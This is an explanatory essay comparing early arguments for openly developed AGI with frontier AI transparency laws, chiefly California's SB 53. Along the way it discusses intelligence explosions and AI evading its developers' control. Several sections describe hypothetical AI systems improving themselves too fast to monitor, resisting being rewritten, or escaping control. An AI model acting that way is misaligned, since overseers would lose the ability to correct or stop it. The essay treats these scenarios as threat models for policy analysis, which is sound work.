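# Frontier AI transparency laws and whistleblower protections, measured against the early idea of openly developed AGI

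## What did early advocates of open AGI development want outsiders to see?

Frontier AI transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government about them, for example which dangers they test for or what has gone wrong. Other measures from 2023 to 2026 deal with reports on computing power, protection for employees who speak up, and outside audits. Between about 1998 and 2016, years before much of this AI development was under way, a few futurists and AI researchers had already argued that outsiders should be able to watch people build powerful AI.

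### The basic terms

Most of those writers had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Today's laws deal instead with frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second nonstop, would need about 116 days to reach it. Part of the measure's appeal is that it excludes hobbyists.

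Surveillance is when people in authority watch those under them, as when police film a street. Sousveillance is the reverse, as when someone on the street films the police.

Several early advocates of open AGI development treated publishing a design and reporting on one's conduct as a single demand, though the two are separate. Releasing software as open source lets anyone read, run and change it. For a modern AI model, the equivalent includes releasing the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which gives anyone who downloads them a working copy. A company can explain how it tested a model, who decided to release it and what it uses the model for without releasing anything others could run. It can also release the weights without disclosing any of that.

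Early advocates of open AGI development wanted outsiders to be able to learn that a project exists, how its system is designed, what it can do and how its builders behave. We can call this "observable development".

### Watching the watchers

The general case for openness came before anyone applied it to AGI. *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of David Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998), describes two cities of the near future with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city, only the police can see the pictures, while in the second, any citizen can view any camera in town, including the ones inside police headquarters and the camera control room.

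Brin, a physicist and science-fiction novelist, took surveillance cameras for granted. Britain already had more than 300,000 of them. The open question was who could look through them, and Brin cared about it mostly because people in charge make mistakes. He argued that only criticism can correct those mistakes, but it is what people in charge least like to hear. The criticism therefore has to come from people they cannot shut out.

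The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that information is worth more to those who already have power, so opening everything to everyone widens the gap. Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that secrets widen it faster. He also proposed setting the powerful against each other, such as regulators against moguls, and letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organisations. This proposal matters a good deal for AI because hardly any citizen could make sense of a frontier model's code, and someone would have to do it for them. In January 2026, Brin (2026) applied the same logic to AI systems, calling for them to be diverse enough to hold one another accountable.

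The word "sousveillance" came from Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who built wearable cameras and computers. Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) formed it from the French words for "below" and "to watch". Their best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, which led to the officers' trial. They also staged five performances in 2001, some of which took wearable cameras into shops that film their customers but dislike being filmed by them.

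Holliday needed nobody's permission, which was much of the point of sousveillance. Mann and colleagues were wary of regulation, which they thought as much a pacifier as a solution, because it leaves information with outside agencies over which individuals have little power. By their standard, a law under which companies report in confidence to a state office would not count as sousveillance, because one authority would be watching another. Their own method is also hard to apply to AI companies, since a bystander cannot film a training run. The closest equivalent to Holliday at an AI company is probably an employee with access to internal documents.

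### From cities to AGI projects

Jamais Cascio, a futurist, argued for openness in the technologies themselves. In April 2000 Cascio had debated Bill Joy, the Sun Microsystems engineer who wanted an international regime to control AI and nanotechnology much as states control nuclear weapons. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) countered that attempts to control a powerful technology drive it underground, into the hands of secretive agencies, sects and corporations. Cascio reasoned that the defences against these technologies depend on knowledge, as the technologies do, and that knowledge grows faster the more people have it. The paper drew an analogy with computer viruses, where a few people will misuse published source code but many more will use it to find and repair the flaws.

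Most of this is an argument for sharing designs. Transparency in the narrower sense is a side benefit, because hiding or overselling what a technology will do is harder when people everywhere can read the plans.

Cascio suggested five modest first steps. Four were for governments, universities and lawmakers, who would lift the limits on academic discussion that followed the attacks of September 2001, use open software in public institutions, put publicly funded research in the public domain, and loosen intellectual property law. Only the fifth concerned the developers, who "should open their research to the public". Cascio thought this was the critical step but proposed no way to make anyone take it. He hoped early successes would draw others in.

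Cascio recognized that tools change faster than culture, and that technology "keeps lapping society" as the singularity (the point at which smarter-than-human machines transform the world) approaches. Cascio thought central control suited slow-moving times, and so saw this speed as a reason against it. According to *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Cascio proposed at that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco that the development of greater-than-human AI be open-sourced.

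The most careful version of the argument came a year later. Bill Hibbard, in *Open Source AI* (2008), began from a familiar problem in politics and business. Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had spent years writing open-source software. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Specialised societies leave many decisions to experts, who act as agents for everyone else.
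2. Any agent may serve personal interests at the expense of the people represented. Hibbard's word for this is corruption.
3. The essential tool against corruption is transparency, which means making the agent's decisions and circumstances known to those people.
4. The people who design superhuman AI, and those who control the money for it, will settle matters for all of humanity. They are therefore humanity's agents, "whether they like it or not".
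5. Law and public opinion should recognise this, and once they do, transparency follows, including an open-source design.

An obvious objection to the fourth step is that nobody appointed these agents. Hibbard conceded that current law and opinion did not treat AI designers as agents, so the claim is best read as a proposal about what the law should become. The fifth step looks weaker. The third step calls for knowledge of the agent's decisions and circumstances, and a published design gives only a little of that. It would not reveal who gets to use the system first, or whether a deadline cut the testing short.

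Hibbard did make a separate argument that requires outsiders to see the code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed designing an AI that could be mathematically proven friendly to humans. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible. Without one, he argued, the next best thing is to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even with a proof, somebody has to check it, since published proofs often contain errors.

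Hibbard argued that benign developers must out-compete bad actors who download the design, with democratic governments supplying the resources. He answered the worry about a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it in days or months, by arguing that progress will be gradual. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets. Elites who hold nuclear weapons have reason not to use them, he argued, because using them destroys wealth and legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would lose neither wealth nor power and could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This argument seems to me unsentimental and still hard to dismiss.

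<!-- Correction: delete the last sentence of the paragraph above ("This seems to me-free of sentiment..."); it is a drafting slip. -->

In 2009 Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source AGI project OpenCog, wrote a short note on sousveillance for the *Cosmist Manifesto* blog, *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone*. The title comes from an Isaac Asimov story about a device that lets everyone spy on everyone. Goertzel used "sousveillance" more broadly than Mann, to mean a society in which all see all, and did not decide whether such a society would be good. The note does not discuss AGI projects. Goertzel raised similar doubts in an interview with Brin, excerpted in Futurismic's *David Brin talks sousveillance*. Brin expected people to learn to look away when nobody was doing harm. Goertzel could also imagine endless spying becoming the culture, or companies imposing mutual watching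 on their own staff. One reader asked who would enforce reciprocal accountability, which neither speaker addresses in the excerpt.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) is the more useful text for AI. Goertzel and Joel Pitt preferred open development but acknowledged that this was an intuition, with qualitative arguments on both sides. They distrusted self-appointed elites and thought a public codebase attracts a level of criticism that a private one rarely gets. They also argued that a closed group is less secure than it looks, because outsiders can seize it and members can defect. But they recognized the risk that terrorists would copy an open project. Terrorist groups had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print, but Goertzel and Pitt admitted that nobody could say how far that would hold.

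Then, while explaining why governments would fail to ban AGI, they wrote that monitoring its development "would be next to impossible" after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it plain to the public and to politicians that useful human-level AGI is near. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. Other countries can detect the physical effects of nuclear tests from far away, but an AI project has no effects as obvious. Acting before that moment would be no easier, because nobody could draw a usable line between ordinary AI and early AGI. A workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusions.

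If they were right, openness reaches only the builders who choose it, and the project most worth watching is the one that stays hidden. But their argument assumes there is nothing to measure. Training compute can be measured, though it tracks capability only roughly.

### One petition, two demands

In March 2016, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues called for "transparency about what AI is used for and how it works" in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that knowing how AI works would let the world's computer scientists look for vulnerabilities and propose fixes, as the Linux community does. Knowing what AI is used for would let people notice when a system is trying to persuade them to buy a product or back a candidate, and press for treaties on military uses. They also expected groups to expose the public to risk if they felt they were falling behind in a race,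 and wanted the public to know in time to prevent it.

The *Transparent AI* petition, which Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues put online with the Ethiopian firm iCog Labs, asked people to agree that advanced AI should be developed "in a transparent and open way". Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, objected almost immediately to combining transparency with openness. In Hibbard's (2016) discussion thread, *Getting the word out about the petition*, she said that transparency about how AI is used and how it works was very important, but that open-sourcing advanced AI was dangerous, especially if laypeople had buggy code.

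The next day Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, confirmed that the petition included a call for open source. But the stated goal was public opinion in favour of transparency and "against secret, large-scale AI projects". That is a narrower target that a regulator could work with, since it covers projects that are both large and secret and leaves hobbyists alone.

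Hibbard later offered a partial answer to the detection problem. Hibbard's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems* argues that malicious developers need data about the world more than they need algorithms, and that gathering the data will reveal them. This is a guess about how AI would develop, and a developer who trains on data already collected would not be revealed in this way.

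Hibbard and Goertzel wrote the petition together, and Goertzel's website lists it beside Hibbard's 2008 paper. Similarities between these writers' proposals and the laws of 2023 to 2026 do not show that any legislator had read the proposals.

### What a developer can be open about

Krakovna complained that one word covered two things. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, listed more in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He named source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and later in the paper added a project's expectations, plans and governance structure. A developer can be open about some of these and closed about others, and each comes in degrees. At the extreme, Bostrom imagined a laboratory with webcams and microphones always on, so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings, much like the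 arrangement for police in Brin's second city.

The assessments below are Bostrom's, with a plain description of what each kind of openness gives an outsider.

| Kind of openness | What an outsider gets | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | How the system works, perhaps enough to copy it | Probably good in the near term; risky near the arrival of very advanced AI, because it tightens the race |
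| Data | What the system learned from | Much like source code, with users' privacy as a further concern |
| Safety techniques | How the developer means to control the system | Good, so long as other secrets do not leak along with it |
| Capabilities and expectations | What the system can do and what may come next | Mixed: better oversight and preparation, possibly a tighter race |
| Values, goals and governance | What the project is for and who runs it | Generally welcome |

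Bostrom's most useful point for judging disclosure laws is that people need to know about capabilities, goals and plans, but not the code, if the aim is to let society see what is coming and prepare. Cascio, Hibbard and the petition had all called for more openness than that aim requires, and the additional openness was what frightened their critics.

However, outsiders can do much less to find faults if they see only a published summary of test results and not the code. Bostrom noted that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they run into evidence of their mistakes about safety less often, and that outsiders working on the actual system may be less prone to this. So what to open depends on whether the aim is to warn outsiders or to get their help finding faults.

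### Four questions, and who gets the answers

Taken together, the proposals suggest four things to ask about any arrangement for watching AI development. Can outsiders tell:

1. that a project exists, and how large it is?
2. how its system is designed?
3. what the system can do, and how it behaves?
4. how its builders conduct themselves?

A good answer to one question does not answer the others. Open source answers the second question very well and helps with the third, since anyone with enough computing power can run the system and test it. It does little for the fourth, where Hibbard's argument began. Goertzel and Pitt thought the first was hopeless, and the other three depend on it, because nobody can ask about a system they have never heard of.

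It also matters which outsiders are meant, because they have very different powers. Members of the public can vote, protest or stop buying, but most of them cannot evaluate a technical claim. A government can compel answers and order a project to stop, but it may also want the technology for itself. Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities would make it easier for a state to see when to take over a leading project. Auditors have the skills to evaluate technical claims, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, and often cannot disclose it. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a similar role, a trusted neutral party that monitors progress at several organisations and helps settle disputes between them.

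Public disclosure is awkward because it also informs a company's rivals, who understand it faster than anyone else and have the most to gain from it. Brin and Cascio wanted everyone to see everything, so they hardly had to consider who should see what. Lawmakers have to decide this for each item a company discloses. A company might publish its test results, give its compute figures to a ministry in confidence, and show its safety measures only to an auditor.

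## Why might openness fail if AI improves very fast?

A company can publish its test results, report its computing power to a ministry and show its safety measures to an auditor, but none of this helps if nobody has time to act on it. An AI might go from harmless to uncontrollable within weeks, while a government can take months to agree on an order.

### The argument about time

The objection has three premises:

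1. An AI may pass quickly from a state in which people can easily stop it to one in which they cannot.
2. Outsiders need time to notice the change, decide what to do and do it.
3. Watching protects people only if it leads someone to act before the AI is beyond control.

Being able to observe AI development protects people only if outsiders have time to notice a change, decide how to respond and act before the change is complete.

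Transparency mainly shortens the reporting lag, the time before someone with the power to act learns of a change in an AI. Suppose a dangerous change takes 30 days, and regulators learn of it after 15 days, need 60 more to agree on an order and another 10 to enforce it. The response takes 85 days. Perfect transparency would cut that to 70 days, which is still 40 days longer than the change itself.

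The objection is that openness becomes useless if AI improves faster than a certain speed. There are two possible replies. First, T begins with the first recognisable sign of danger, which may come long before the danger itself. Second, D can be very short if officials have decided beforehand what they will do. Most of the early dispute was about the first reply.

The argument about time differs from the worry that published designs help reckless builders, though people often confuse the two. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) gave that worry its best-known form. In it, Dr. Good wants to test an AI for years before switching it on, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the plans, Dr. Amoral downloads them and skips the testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is built. This is a reason not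 to release code, but it has little force against publishing test results, because nobody can run those as an AI. The argument about time applies to test results too, and would apply even if the world had only one AI project.

### Why the change might be sudden

In 1965, I. J. Good proposed that machines smart enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credit him with the basic idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

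In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued in detail that AI ability could jump suddenly. People learn and pass on what they learn, but they have never rewritten their own brains. An AI could rewrite its own code, including the parts that do the rewriting, so each gain might make the next one easier.

Yudkowsky's main analogy was the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. A reaction sustains itself if each fission causes at least one further fission on average, and otherwise dies out. The team added layers of graphite and uranium slowly and steadily, yet Fermi calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. Yudkowsky applied this to AI by comparing a system in which each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements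 with one in which it triggers 1.0006.

If each round produces 0.9994 times as many improvements as the last, one initial improvement leads to about 1,700 in all (1 divided by 0.0006) and then the process stops. If the ratio is 1.0006, the process never stops, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. An outsider who measured the two systems early on would hardly see a difference.

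But this shows only that slow, steady work can produce an abrupt change, not how fast things move afterwards. If each round of improvement takes a day, 1,155 rounds take more than three years, during which a legislature could do a good deal. If each takes a minute, they take 19 hours. Fermi's team could work out how quickly neutrons multiply, but in 2008 nobody knew the equivalent figure for AI.

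Yudkowsky had separate reasons to expect rapid progress. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. He imagined that such a mind would need about a week to get its own fast means of manipulating matter, after which events would run on its timescale, though he admitted that this was only a scenario he had thought of. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the less extreme claim that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. The argument about time depends mostly on whether it would take years or months.

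Yudkowsky concluded that people cannot count on advance warning, since past technological revolutions usually came without it. He also concluded that a safety method cannot assume programmers will be able to monitor or rewrite an AI against its will. He considered an AI that does not want to hurt anyone the one indispensable protection.

Yudkowsky also described a world in which disclosure laws would work. He called a strategy "majoritarian" if it succeeds when most builders behave well. Under such a strategy, legislation close in spirit to a modern transparency law could require researchers to report publicly how they keep their AIs friendly. Some would still make mistakes, but a safe majority might be enough. Yudkowsky thought this could work only if no single defector could cause a global catastrophe. He thought AI was more likely to make sharp jumps in intelligence, which would break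 that condition.

He would not put narrow bounds on any of this. He argued partly that a plan made for a sudden jump still works if AI improves slowly, while a plan made for slow improvement fails catastrophically if there is a jump. If no jump came, people could switch to the majoritarian strategy. I find this less reassuring than it sounds, because he also said that majoritarian strategies take years or decades to build, so people who waited to see how fast AI was moving might switch too late.

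### Would one project leave the rest behind?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read a draft of the chapter and questioned one step in its argument. In *Two draft papers*, a post to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2006) asked why one fairly isolated AI would suddenly go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful.

Hanson argued that knowledge mostly comes in small pieces and grows in the largest group that can share them. Genes spread within a species, so one family's improvements are small beside those it receives from everyone else. People share ideas through language, with the same result. An AI that traded with others and copied from them would be part of this larger system. To break away, it would need a far better way of producing knowledge, and sharing within itself would have to be vastly easier than sharing with outsiders. A person's thoughts already reach one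 another far more easily than they reach anyone else, yet most innovation still comes from ideas shared between people.

In blog posts from late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI could improve itself very rapidly, which they called "foom." The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

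Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

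Yudkowsky replied that newcomers had taken over before, and human brains were the obvious case. He thought they differed from Engelbart's team partly in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. Engelbart's engineers got better tools, but the tools didn't improve their brains.

Hanson also listed factors that decide how far a winner gets ahead, including information leaks, which let rivals copy the leader, and shared standards, which make the leaks easier to use. He attributed the fairly even spread of gains from farming and industry mainly to leakier information. Yudkowsky accepted the list, but expected AI projects with different values to share less readily than Engelbart had shared the mouse. He added that other people put their hopes in trust-busting, which depends on how well someone monitors the competitors (N) and how quickly they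 can enforce limits (A).

If Hanson was right, openness does some good before any emergency, because it stops one project from getting far ahead. This answers only part of the objection, because several evenly matched projects could all still improve faster than a government can respond.

### Sutskever's reason for closing up

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everything it developed would be available to everyone, and that many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check. In a Slate Star Codex essay written in response, Scott Alexander agreed that this plan made most sense if AI moved slowly from below human ability to above it. But in a hard takeoff, where AI improves very fast, he argued that an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January might be building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Giving everyone an AI would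 then have little point, because soon nobody would control any of them.

Alexander's evidence was mostly historical. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He suggested that researchers might need only a few basic principles to reach the level of a cow, and could then just simulate more neurons.

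Alexander used the argument about time only in passing, while asking why anyone should fear a company with a monopoly on AI. He reasoned that a government would probably act if it noticed someone becoming a quarter as powerful as itself, so the company could win only by moving "too quickly for the government to notice or respond to". In a slow takeoff, he was therefore relying on officials to notice the company's growing power, but he did not explain how they would. A disclosure law is one way to make sure they do.

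Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, sent the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016 and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. The exchange became public through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it. The same day, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever summarised the essay's concern that if a hard takeoff occurs, meaning AI improves very fast, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI.

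Sutskever concluded that as AI got closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", with Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, copied in.

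The main text of OpenAI's public reply to Musk quoted the line about becoming less open but not the sentence about a hard takeoff (OpenAI, 2024). The programmer Simon Willison posted both paragraphs a day later (Willison, 2024).

Sutskever's reasoning is the Dr. Amoral argument, with the added claim that fast progress would make the mistake impossible to undo. It supports withholding designs and code late in development, but not test results, plans or the names of the people in charge, and the email mentions none of these three. Openness as a way to attract staff is also very different from what Hibbard wanted.

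### Hibbard's answer: learning is slow and computers are big

Hibbard's 2008 answer was that progress would be gradual. Before AI reached human level, people would get used to voice interfaces and household robots, which would start them thinking about what was coming and lead to real political debate. After it reached human level, an intelligence explosion might still be years or even decades away, because brains need time to learn through contact with the world. He expected democratic governments to use that time to win the race.

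The second part matters most, and the comparison with brains is shaky because every child has to start learning from the beginning, while an AI's builders can copy what it has learned.

Hibbard also applied the objection to Yudkowsky's institute, which wanted strict constraints on AI design. He asked who would enforce them if not governments, and whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments had time to react.

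In March 2016 Hibbard replied to Alexander directly, with a different argument:

1. The first human-level AI will need computing on a scale that only a few institutions have.
2. The system that wins the race will already use that computing fairly efficiently, so neither its resources nor its efficiency is likely to jump again.
3. Intelligence also depends on knowledge, and gaining knowledge takes interaction with the world, which limits the speed.
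4. A fast takeoff is therefore unlikely.
5. Early systems will also be hard to hide, because of the resources they use and their dealings with the world.

The second step is the weakest. A system only has to be more efficient than its rivals to win a race, and it may still be very far from the best possible efficiency.

Hibbard had another reason to doubt that adding neurons would be easy. Mammal brains differ ten-thousandfold in volume, but the number of links separating one neuron from another stays at about 2.6, and the number of connections per neuron rises with brain size. If AI works the same way, a system with ten times the neurons would need more than ten times the connections.

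Hibbard conceded that open source might help a Dr. Evil or a Dr. Amoral, but argued that governments under public pressure could find and stop secret projects, with AI helping in the search. This assumes that large computing projects are visible, which recent compute-reporting rules test. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had thought that the barrier to dangerous AI was missing knowledge, that there were no large installations like uranium centrifuges to watch, and that "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop".

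Hibbard also trusted officials less than Alexander did. He thought AI was so complex that companies could easily capture their regulators, and that only an informed public would prevent it. His example was Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret.

### Goertzel's answer: the danger comes after an obvious milestone

Goertzel's reply, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), appeared on his blog, Multiverse According to Ben, between Hibbard's two replies. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible and would not estimate the odds. But he thought it very unlikely before an AI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent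 human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual.

Goertzel proposed that researchers build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. Humanity would then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. Meanwhile, he wanted the work to proceed "carefully and openly". He worried more about nasty people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

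Goertzel's claim is about when a hard takeoff could start and, unlike Hibbard's, doesn't cover how long people would have after the milestone. If the takeoff began a week later, everyone would have seen the signal, but humanity would not have time to decide what to do unless it had decided beforehand. The problem is worse if, as Goertzel later argued with Pitt, monitoring would be next to impossible once such a public milestone had passed.

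Yudkowsky's answer to a fast takeoff was to get the AI's goals right before it began. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe in advance, partly because he thought nobody could turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal. If he is right, giving up observation would not leave people with a more reliable way to make AI safe.

In 2026 Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, restated the case for open AGI, this time replying to proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. He now saw the early stages of self-improvement as already under way, with each generation of coding agents helping to build the next. Whether openness is safer, he argued, depends on seven things:

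- whether AGI needs giant computers that outsiders can watch
- whether people can tell what it is doing
- how suddenly it improves
- whether someone can break off a copy and run it alone
- whether a large shared network stays ahead of such copies
- whether AI favours attack or defence
- who is in charge, and how competent and well-meaning they are

Goertzel no longer offered a view on speed: "I will not pretend to know the speed of takeoff; nobody does." He claimed that a takeoff is safer if people can understand it, however fast it is. His system, Hyperon, keeps some of its reasoning as logical steps and programs that people can inspect, and he wants to run it on a network with no central owner.

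Being able to read an AI's reasoning would shorten N, and might shorten D by making it clearer what has gone wrong. But a readable record is of little use if it grows faster than anyone can read it. Goertzel also had a stake in the answer, as he acknowledged. He named weak points too, such as an attacker who needs only a brief lead in one field, like the design of biological weapons.

The two petitioners, Hibbard and Goertzel, now disagree about the hardware AGI would need. Hibbard's defence of openness depended on AGI needing enormous computers. Goertzel expects AGI to run on ordinary scattered machines, and says a pause would then be unenforceable because there would be no large installation to monitor. If so, outsiders would also lose Hibbard's way of finding a secret project, which relied on its computers being large.

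### What the replies predict

All these replies make claims that events could contradict.

| Prediction | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves gradually up to human level, and political debate starts on the way | Hibbard, 2008 | Human-level AI arrives before the public has met weaker systems |
| There may be years or decades between human-level AI and an explosion | Hibbard, 2008 | Systems far beyond human level follow within months |
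| Only a few institutions can build the first human-level systems | Hibbard, 2016 | A small group builds one with modest computing |
| Governments can detect secret projects | Hibbard, 2016 | A large project stays hidden until its builders reveal it |
| A hard takeoff is very unlikely before an AI has obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human | Multiverse According to Ben, 2010 | An AI that is plainly below that level starts improving itself explosively |
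| Advanced AI can run on ordinary, scattered computers | Goertzel, 2026 | The leading systems go on needing giant data centres |
| An isolated AI is unlikely to outgrow everyone else, because knowledge spreads | Hanson, 2006 | One project pulls far ahead and others cannot copy it |

Several of these depend on when AI reaches "human level", which may be hard to determine. An AI can be far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others, so two people could look at the same system and disagree about whether the years or decades Hibbard hoped for had begun.

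## What must AI companies now disclose by law?

"Human level" would make a poor legal test because it is so hard to define. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, instead uses two measurable quantities, the computation used to train a model and the revenue of the company behind it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

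### From a veto to a disclosure law

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored the settings in which people used them.

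Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the group published in June 2025, described an approach called "trust but verify". Companies know their own models best, so the state should draw on that knowledge, but outsiders need ways to check what the companies tell them. The working group endorsed no particular bill. It recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harm.

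The working group used the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that companies were telling the public little. The index scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once people were using them.

The working group also had to consider when to regulate. An international panel of scientists had described an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may turn out useless, but waiting for proof could make it impossible to reduce a risk if AI abilities leap suddenly. The working group proposed policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure and incident reports. That is sensible if AI improves over years, but if it leaps within weeks, the evidence may come only as the harm occurs.

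Three weeks after the report, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, into a transparency bill. The July version, described in Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, would have protected both employees and contractors who revealed critical risks, while the final act's new protections cover only certain employees. The July version would also have required companies to report serious incidents to the attorney general, who can sue them. Under the final act, those reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.

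The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeat several of the working group's principles almost verbatim. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments of transparency. The matching sentence in the act leaves out third-party evaluations.

The biggest change from SB 1047 is that nothing in SB 53 forbids a company to release a dangerous model.

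### Whom SB 53 covers

The act defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

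Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and send the state information about internal use of their models.

The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier disclosure duties, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained an enormous model without selling anything. Such a laboratory would still have the basic duties, but SB 53 sets no fine for ignoring them, because its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. For anyone worried about a well-funded project that stays quiet until it has something decisive, this gap matters more than the exemption for start-ups.

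The compute test has the weakness that Newsom identified in SB 1047, which used the same 10^26 figure. Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers were getting better results by using more computing power while a model runs, which a training threshold doesn't count, and that building a model of a given ability took less computing power than before. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

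By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company. The legislature would have to pass any change.

SB 53 also contains no register of developers. The public learns that a company is covered when the company publishes its framework or releases a model, so the act is least useful for learning about projects that developers keep secret.

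### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of these things:

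- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A few invented cases show where the boundaries probably lie.

| Case | Within the definition? |
|---|---|
| A model coaches a group through making a pathogen that kills 60 people, with help they could not have found elsewhere | Yes |
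| A model escapes its developer's control and destroys $2 billion of property | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model through every step of a hack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not, because a person was overseeing the attack |
| A model runs 1,000 unconnected frauds costing $2 million each | Probably not, because no single incident reaches $1 billion |
| News about a model wipes $100 billion off share prices | No, because lost share value does not count |
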